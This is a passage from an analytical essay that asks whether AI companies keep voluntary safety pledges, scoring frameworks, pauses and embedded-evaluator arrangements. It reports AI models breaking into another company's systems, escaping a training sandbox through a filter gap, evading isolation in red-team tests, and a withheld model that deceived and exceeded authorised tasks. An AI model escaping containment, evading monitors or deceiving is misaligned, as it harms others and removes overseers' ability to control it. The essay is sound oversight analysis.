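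Transformer also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the commitments name. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which might be an early sign of the ability to self-copy. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned Wang and colleagues' point for covering all the listed dangers.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because signatories were to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed, some with less time than others. The UK government was still adding names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, 12 companies published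 a framework.

Sources differ on how many signatories have broken their pledges. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight, including all three Chinese signatories. Others leave out IBM and Samsung and count six: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that IBM summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

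In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the content of the 12 published frameworks. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a French nonprofit. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for most of the criteria and another did it for the governance criteria, then two more checked that the scores were consistent between companies.

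Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, and much of the shortfall is therefore a matter of choice. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms an outsider could verify.

These scores rate the text of a policy, not whether the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that smaller developers may find it easier to publish ambitious frameworks because they face less pressure to carry them out. The third-highest score, 24%, went to G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

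The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as documents. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent each company 35 questions, and five companies responded. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, from A+ (worth 4.3) to F (worth 0), for the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

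The next table sets its results beside the Seoul record and Stelling and colleagues' scores:

| Company | Signed in Seoul or later | Public framework by June 2026 | Score for the framework's text (2025) | Overall grade (2026, out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 21% | 1.32 |
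| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | No | None | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | None | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 16% | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | None | 0.47 |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | None | 0.33 |

Two of the nine graded companies did not sign the Seoul pledge. One of them, Alibaba, received nearly the same grade as Z.ai, which signed. Mistral also signed but came last, behind both non-signatories. Nine companies are too few to prove much, and the reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation. But among the companies that published no framework, those that signed did not behave better than those that did not. The three highest-graded companies already had frameworks before the summit.

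The institute campaigns on the issues it grades. It organised both the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month moratorium and a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, and one of its indicators gives credit for endorsing the 2025 statement. It also gives companies credit for signing voluntary texts, a practice that one of its own reviewers treated with some scorn, and it has to assume that official company reports are truthful. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C after the previous edition, but the institute had added indicators on military use and serious incidents, so the lower grade may not mean that its conduct got worse.

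Mistral has not published a safety framework, but it may have written one. It signed the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to send a framework to the European Commission's AI Office. Sending one without publishing it would satisfy the code but not Mistral's Seoul promise to publish.

### A broken promise: OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Every group inside an AI developer competes for computing power, so this promise required a bigger sacrifice than anything in the White House text of the same month.

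OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, days after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced they were leaving. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the company never came close to providing the promised share. About six people familiar with the work told him that the team got much less in each quarterly allocation and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled for computing power. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, the New Yorker in April 2026 put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

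OpenAI promised a specific share of its computing power but had not said how that share would be counted. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. When OpenAI dissolved the team, it was still on schedule under the last reading but behind under the 5% reading. Even if the company's total computing power had doubled since July 2023, 2% of the new total would equal only 4% of the old one, which is less than 5%.

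Because OpenAI dissolved the team, it matters less which reading of the promise is right. OpenAI may have moved the promised computing power to other safety researchers, but it did not answer Fortune's request for comment. The closest thing to an explanation came from Altman and Brockman. Responding to Leike's criticism, they said the company would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing and less on theories about future ones. That view is defensible, and many people at other companies share it, but it does not explain why OpenAI refused the requests while the team still existed and the promise still stood. On the evidence so far, OpenAI broke the promise without announcing that it had changed its mind.

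Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. One disagreed with the others about when the shortage began, but none disputed that there was one.

### Documents that came late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limits. In 2023 it had promised the White House a report on every significant new public release. Google said that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short card on 16 April, when the public was already using the model. The 2023 text makes no exception for experimental releases, but it also sets no deadline, so Google kept the promise late. Google also said that it had tested the model before release, and the delay in reporting is not evidence that it hadn't.

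A delay in testing would be more serious than a delay in publishing. The Seoul signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of one of its models finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company. The Seoul text leaves unclear whether use by a developer's own staff counts as deployment, so it is also unclear whether OpenAI broke the promise. OpenAI was the only company to disclose the order of testing and internal use.

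xAI, Elon Musk's company, published a framework in time for the Paris summit, but marked it as a draft and promised a final version within three months. The final version came in August 2025, about three months after that deadline. In July, between the two, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, though its framework included a promise to share the results of its tests. The card also came in August.

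The final framework was late and weaker than the draft. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded them on hacking tests. The final version dropped those thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still credited xAI with quantitative thresholds. The two accounts are compatible because the final text limits how often a model may answer forbidden questions, while the draft limited how capable a model could be before extra safeguards applied.

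xAI may have concluded that the old numbers were too low to indicate real danger. It published no such argument, and it is hard to think well of a company that removes a limit a few weeks after its own product has passed it. Strictly speaking, though, a company that changes a draft has broken nothing.

### Promises that companies rewrote

The Seoul signatories are allowed to change their approach if they publicly give their reasons. Four leading developers have weakened the promises in their frameworks since early 2025, and only two of them explained why.

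| Company and date | Earlier text | Later text | Did it explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Strong safeguards before the release of any high-risk model | OpenAI may adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Yes |
| xAI, August 2025 | Outside experts test the safeguards | xAI "may" show outside experts fuller versions of its documents | No |
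| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Google will update its safety case, and three named councils review decisions | The safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary", and an unnamed "appropriate governance function" reviews decisions | Not clearly |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if the necessary safeguards are not ready | Consider a pause, depending on what rivals do | Yes, at length |

Each of Google's changes is small. The earlier version defined one danger as AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. The later one refers only to "historical rates", so a reader can no longer work out when Google would have crossed the line. The new version also lets Google justify a release by comparing its risk with that of models already on the market. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes, and point out that without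 one, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has learned something or lost interest.

OpenAI's clause attracted more attention because it was so frank. The company said it would use the clause only after confirming that the risks had changed. It would also announce the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions have some value, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

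The argument for the clause is that a careful company protects nobody by withholding a dangerous capability that a careless one has made freely available. The objection is that other companies reason the same way. Anthropic's May 2025 policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the ground that it would then add little to the total risk. Meta's framework applies its strictest measures only to a model that would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. If every developer may lower its safeguards to match the least careful one, they can all do so without breaking their own policies.

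Anthropic backed away from its pledges more than any other developer. Its first framework, in September 2023, promised to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards. This was the best-known promise by any developer to stop. Version 3, in February 2026, no longer promised to pause if other developers did not. Anthropic explained that if one developer stopped while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

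A Future of Life Institute reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stelling and colleagues, after faulting other companies for unexplained changes, cited Anthropic's change as proof that a company can revise its policy openly. Both judgements can be right, because Anthropic was honest about the change but removed the one promise that would have required the greatest sacrifice. Its framework still got the best grade of the nine, a B-, partly for its arrangements for outside reviews.

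Anthropic's openness settles whether it deceived anybody, but not whether it kept its promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. That text makes no exception for what rivals do. Anthropic could reply that it sets its own thresholds and may revise its approach if it explains why, as it did. If that reply is right, each signatory can stop following the strongest sentence in the Seoul commitments whenever it wants.

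Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the institute's findings on these changes as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. Developers have also reversed policies of their own that were outside the four pledge texts. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all banned military uses of their models, then abandoned the bans between 2024 and 2026.

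### The warnings inside OpenAI

The New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings is the most damaging of these stories and the hardest to match with a particular promise. Basu's summary of it does not include OpenAI's side.

OpenAI had made two promises that might apply. In 2023 it promised the White House to empower its trust and safety teams, the vaguest of all the clauses. At the end of 2024 it was already failing Wang and colleagues' test for that indicator, which requires published evidence that the team has resources or authority. It had also published a framework under which an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews dangerous capabilities and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders can accept the remaining risk themselves and even decide without the group. Executives who overruled a warning could therefore have been following the policy.

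If the executives dismissed the warnings without the assessments the framework requires, they violated it. The FTC's demand for OpenAI's documents on security incidents covers this question, and the agency would be better placed than a reporter to find out whether that happened. For now, the report is good evidence of how OpenAI weighed safety against other aims at the time, but weak evidence that it broke a pledge.

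### What the record reveals about motive

The history of the Superalignment team shows that people within a company can disagree about a pledge. Sutskever and Leike ran the team and by all accounts believed in it. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told them that the company had refused their requests for computing power, and other senior managers took part in those decisions. Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and Altman was reinstated. So OpenAI may have meant the promise when it made it, and broken it because the person who cared most about it no longer had any influence. An outsider can't conclude from this evidence that the promise was a display from the beginning, but can conclude that when computing power became scarce, OpenAI preferred to use it for something else.

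The announcement of the team also invited researchers from elsewhere in machine learning to apply. This fits the idea that developers make safety promises partly to attract staff, but a sincere effort would also need staff.

How much a lapse should change an observer's mind depends on how often a committed company would do the same. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer is committed. If 20% of committed developers and 60% of uncommitted ones would quietly let an expensive promise lapse, a lapse lowers the observer's belief to 18%. Now suppose the developer openly rewrites a promise to pause even if rivals do not. If 50% of committed developers would do this because they find the argument about careless rivals convincing, and 60% of uncommitted ones would do it too, the rewriting lowers the belief only to 36%. People who disagree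 about Anthropic's revision mostly disagree about how often a committed developer would make such a change, and the history of the revision does not reveal that rate.

A simple count of broken promises would be unfair to the companies that promise most, because a company with no safety framework, such as DeepSeek, has none to weaken. OpenAI appears so often in this record partly because it published a figure and partly because its former employees talk to reporters. Some of them did so despite exit agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known of that provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it.

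The timing of the four revisions fits several motives. All came after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025 and before the public alarm of September 2026. In that period, safety brought developers less prestige and less favour in Washington, while competition became fiercer. A company would have retreated then whether it had signed for status, had signed to please a president, or sincerely feared falling behind.

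The law may also have encouraged weaker wording. Once California's SB 53 allowed the state to fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, a cautious lawyer would have advised changing "will" to "may", even at a company that fully intended to keep its promises. The Future of Life Institute found that as the deadlines for complying with American and European law approached, developers published fuller frameworks that still lacked clear thresholds and clear authority to stop a release.

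The offers that have replaced the old promises may be more informative. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Hassabis said that he would support a pause too. According to the institute, these offers depend on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that others can verify. None of the companies has defined what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. If only the race keeps a developer from stopping, it has good reason to work out those terms, and it could write them down without losing ground to its rivals.

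## How to tell a display from a commitment

Writing down the terms of a joint pause would cost a developer almost nothing, yet a developer that never wanted to pause would still avoid it, because its rivals might accept. An observer should look for acts like that one, which come easily to a company that cares about safety and are awkward for a company that does not. Five questions help to find them:

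- Would a developer that did not care do the same?
- Did the developer do it where no applause was on offer?
- Can an outsider check it?
- Does breaking it cost anything?
- Did it hold when the price rose?

### Where the questions come from

An observer can apply Spence's separating condition by asking what an uncaring developer would do. This means listing everything that competent managers interested only in profit would gain from the act, such as a calmer regulator, fewer lawsuits and praise, and comparing those gains with the cost. Companies sometimes name some of these gains themselves. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called strong safeguards "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption". If that is right, a developer that cares only about sales should build safeguards too, at least up to the point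 where customers stop noticing the difference.

The question about applause comes from Wolfe's reasoning about unfashionable gifts to the NAACP, which applies equally to anything a developer did before people were watching. The most useful evidence is usually a date, because a company that adopted an expensive practice months before telling anyone probably had some reason other than publicity.

A promise binds a company only if somebody would notice a breach, so it matters what outsiders can check. Until recently, they mostly tested finished models shortly before release. In the worst recent incident, OpenAI's models broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that pre-release tests could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo,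 which tests models for deception, hopes to do the earlier testing itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is sound.

A company that breaks a promise can lose money or reputation, as Fearon and Quek described. Patell and Guest add a stronger kind of commitment, the foreclosure guarantee, which is an act that would make breaking the promise very difficult or impossible. They had governments in mind, but a developer that gave an outside body a working off-switch for its data centres would come close. None of the acts below does.

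Wolfe's socialites dropped the Panthers once hosting the parties began to hurt them, so it matters whether an act continued after it became more burdensome. Even if it did, it may not last. Patell and Guest warn that the gains from breaking a promise may grow, and that the character of whoever made it can change because the people in charge leave or change their minds. OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team seems to have failed partly because of such a change.

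Checking and penalties show how tightly a company has bound itself, but not whether it cares about safety. For many purposes that is enough, because an indifferent company under a contract it cannot escape may be safer to rely on than a well-meaning one whose priorities could change under a new chief executive.

### An early attempt to read companies this way

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They wrote mainly for officials worried that governments will misread one another, but one of their three case studies covers companies that release language models. Using the same four mechanisms as Quek, they classify a public promise to test models as tying hands, money for testing facilities as a sunk cost, continuing verification as an instalment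 cost, and work on making models easier to interpret as a reducible cost, because it may bring benefits later.

Their best-known example is Anthropic's decision to hold back the first version of Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie and his colleagues read the delay as an instalment cost, and as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT appeared to have set off. The comparison was awkward to publish because Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

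The delay gets a mixed result on the five questions. Few start-ups indifferent to safety would have passed up the chance to be first, which counts in Anthropic's favour. But outsiders had only Anthropic's word for when the model was ready and why the company waited, and nothing would have stopped it from releasing the model sooner. The restraint also ended once a rival had released a model. Similarly, Anthropic's 2026 safety framework no longer promises a pause if other developers carry on.

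CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* acknowledges limits to the method. Some signals are accidental, and companies may count costs differently from governments. The openness that would make a signal believable can conflict with privacy and security. The full report adds that signals from one sender can contradict each other.

The report's definition of a costly signal is a weaker point. It calls a signal costly if the sender will lose something by backing down. That fits a public promise but not a testing laboratory, because a company that has already built one has spent the money whether or not it keeps its word. The definition also leaves out who would find the loss too great, so a pledge that every developer signs would count as a costly signal as long as breaking it was embarrassing.

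### OpenAI's pauses

After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which said its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary.

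On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the model had found a gap in the filter on internet address look-ups and that OpenAI's kill switch had failed. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

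The September pause lasted twelve days, or about 3% of a year. OpenAI has not said how much it cost. In August it wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", again without a figure. Nobody outside the company could confirm that the machines were idle, and OpenAI alone decided when its defences were good enough to start again, so the pause was very easy to reverse.

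The best commercial explanation is that OpenAI stopped to fix a fault. A company whose models break into other people's systems can expect lawsuits, nervous customers and investigators, whatever its executives think about human extinction. OpenAI's kill switch had just failed, so continuing would have been reckless by ordinary business standards. Suppose that 90% of committed developers and 70% of uncommitted ones would stop in that position. An observer who initially thought there was a 40% chance that OpenAI was committed should then raise that estimate only to 46%. These rates are guesses, but a much lower figure for uncommitted developers would be hard to defend.

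Three details are stronger evidence of commitment than the pause itself. On 9 September Lehane had written that OpenAI would "slow or stop" work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. Eleven days later the company did so, for the second time in two months, while a rival had publicly said it saw no need to. The pause also began on the day the model escaped, so the company had little time to stage it for an audience.

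OpenAI was also candid about its repairs. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026), published on 23 October, describes how OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. A company interested only in reassurance could have reported that the tests went well.

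The third detail is that OpenAI now runs automated monitors over its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. It estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Over a year, monitoring that work costs far more than stopping it for twelve days. But OpenAI pays this cost over time and could quietly cut it, and outsiders cannot check the figure. The monitoring also drew some publicity, since The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* put the number in its headline and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were heading for the stock market.

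The August hold on the largest training run is harder to assess. By November OpenAI was describing a reinforcement learning run as its largest to date and inviting outsiders to examine it. If this was the run it had put on hold, the hold lasted about as long as it took to build better safeguards, as the company had said it would.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

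Shelving a nearly finished product costs more than delaying an experiment, because the company has already paid to build it. But the loss was smaller than it first looked, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anyone could check that GPT-6.1 did not go on sale, but only OpenAI saw the test results. The company could have reversed the decision at any time, and outsiders would struggle to tell how much the successor differs from the model that failed.

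A profit-seeking company would have had reasons to do the same. Businesses pay for Astra models to act on their behalf, and an agent that deceives its users or goes beyond its instructions makes a bad product. A better version was only weeks away, so an early release might have lost more customers than it won. The news also broke the day before the White House signing, when a story about caution was welcome.

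Still, the shelving is probably better evidence than the pause, which responded to an emergency, the research model's escape. Many customers would not notice a model's tendency to deceive before buying it, and a careless developer could have shipped the model with a warning and fixed it later. A cautious observer might raise their estimate of OpenAI's commitment a little further, and would raise it more if an outside evaluator had seen the failed tests.

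### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised, in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", to give outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic comparable to an employee's. Altman then made the same promise for OpenAI, on 12 September according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post in a newsletter on AI. These resident evaluators would be close to the invented example of auditors who work inside a company and publish what they find, so the terms matter a great deal.

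Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had company equipment and a workspace. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Of these, Apollo and Transluce published detailed terms, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) respectively.

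| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| What the company may remove from a report | Information in narrow categories, fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
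| What the evaluators may say about it | Whether they think the removal justified | How it affects their conclusions | Whether it meaningfully affected their conclusions |

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. OpenAI may ask its assessors to delay publication as well as to remove information.

#### METR at Anthropic

METR had criticised Anthropic before the company gave it more access. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The added access is some evidence of commitment, because a management that wanted only a respectable endorsement might have looked for a gentler evaluator.

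METR published its next findings on 5 November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the danger was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by July. Five days later, in an amended filing for the share sale, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed.

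The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is less encouraging. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and it is a safety argument, but the removal leaves readers unable to check METR's reasoning. METR also wrote that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, not just information in the narrow categories announced three weeks earlier. The assessment may have begun under an older agreement, but if later reports carry the same sentence, Anthropic will have delivered less than it announced.

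Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the whole arrangement is nearly worthless. Gyges points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank cannot send its examiners away, but Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has.

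Gyges is right about the authority. The criticism of METR's independence is harder to reconcile with what METR has published. A sceptic could answer that METR's complaints have been easy to tolerate, since each time it endorsed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. A report that finds the risk high would test METR's independence.

Anthropic could easily end the arrangement, but not quietly, because METR's reports would stop and METR could explain why. The embarrassment would be an audience cost in Fearon's sense. Otherwise, the arrangement mainly takes staff time and exposes secrets to six outsiders. The best commercial explanation is that Anthropic, which was about to sell shares and had committed under the White House accord to hire an outside auditor or evaluator, wanted credibility from the best-known evaluator available. Suppose that 60% of committed developers and 20% of uncommitted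 ones would have given a recent critic access on these terms. An observer's belief that Anthropic is committed should then rise from 40% to about 67%, a much larger change than the pause deserved.

#### OpenAI's four assessors

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, which must approve each person and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

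NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that several researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is a serious gap because the staff who know about an ignored warning may not be on the list.

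OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

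Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the programme as carrying out the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. Compliance with the accord is also the best commercial explanation for the programme. OpenAI goes a long way towards satisfying the accord's demand for an outside auditor by giving four respected names some desks and computing time. The work should also improve the product. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks like contract work.

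Some of the terms still go further than a company would need if it only wanted to look good. OpenAI let Apollo explain publicly what it could not examine. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The list of refusals may be the most useful part of the pilot, since it will record choices that OpenAI would not have advertised.

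### The acts beside a signature

| Act | Would an uncaring developer do the same? | Without applause? | Can an outsider check it? | Does breaking it cost anything? | Did it hold when the price rose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the White House accord | Yes | No, the president hosted it | Only some steps, such as hiring an auditor | Embarrassment | Too early to tell |
| OpenAI's September pause | Probably | Largely, since it began on the day of the escape | No | Nothing, since OpenAI chose when to resume | Yes, for twelve days |
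| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Possibly, with a successor weeks away | Unclear | That OpenAI withheld it, but not why | Little | Yes, for one model |
| METR's access at Anthropic | Less likely | No, and a share sale was near | Yes, through METR, apart from what Anthropic removes | Embarrassment, because METR could explain why it left | So far, through two unwelcome reviews |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Quite possibly | No | In part, within an agreed scope | Little, because the pilots end anyway | In part, since the access is narrower than Altman promised |

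Every act is better evidence of commitment than the signature, though none does well on all five questions. All are weakest on penalties, because either company could stop and face only some bad press. Neither has deposited money or given up the right to make a decision.

### Where the tests mislead

A sincere company can also do useful things that require little sacrifice. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for a pilot study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Taking part required little sacrifice and came months before the public alarm, and it gave outsiders a rare comparison between companies. Google and Meta, which stayed away from Paris, both took part. An observer who looked only for sacrifice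 would give them no credit for it. If an uncaring company would have done the same, the act is no reason to think better or worse of a company.

Expensive acts can mislead in the other direction. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build the capacity to evaluate models from the inside. That is the largest figure for any act in this section, but $200 million a year is only about 0.01% of the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic is seeking, and a company can revise what it expects to spend. The partnership could also help sales, since Accenture's customers are businesses that might buy AI. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. This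 admission is more to the company's credit than the billion dollars, because it would not appear in an advertisement.

Poor companies have the opposite problem. A small developer that rents its computing power may be unable to spend an extra fifth on monitoring, or to leave a cluster idle for twelve days while a customer waits. It may not be able to hire evaluators at any price, since few people can do the work and Gyges thinks METR is already short of staff. Small developers can fairly be judged on steps that take a similar share of any budget, such as reporting an incident promptly or letting whoever tests the model publish the results.

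Two of the questions also conflict, because an act with no audience is usually one that nobody can check. A company that acts quietly gets credit for modesty only if somebody later finds out, and once observers start to reward modesty, a company can arrange to be found out. There is no complete defence against this, but documents written at the time, of the sort that the FTC has demanded, are better evidence than a well-informed newspaper story.

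Judging companies by whether they kept a pledge when it became harder to keep favours those that have had a crisis. OpenAI had an occasion to show restraint in September because a model had escaped. A developer whose models never escaped would have had no such occasion, and one that failed to notice an escape would look the same from outside. Anthropic's decision not to pause in August could therefore reflect better safeguards, as the company claimed, or less willingness to stop. Outsiders can at least examine the 186-page risk report that Anthropic offered in support, and METR examined part of it.

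The timing of support for a law is also easy to misread. On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four California bills, some of which, Lehane wrote, it had not supported in the past. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI endorsed them when doing so carried the least risk for the company. But Newsom could still veto them, as he had an AI safety bill in 2024. One of the four, AB 1405, would set requirements for the independence and accountability of AI auditors. For now, each company negotiates those terms with its own auditors.
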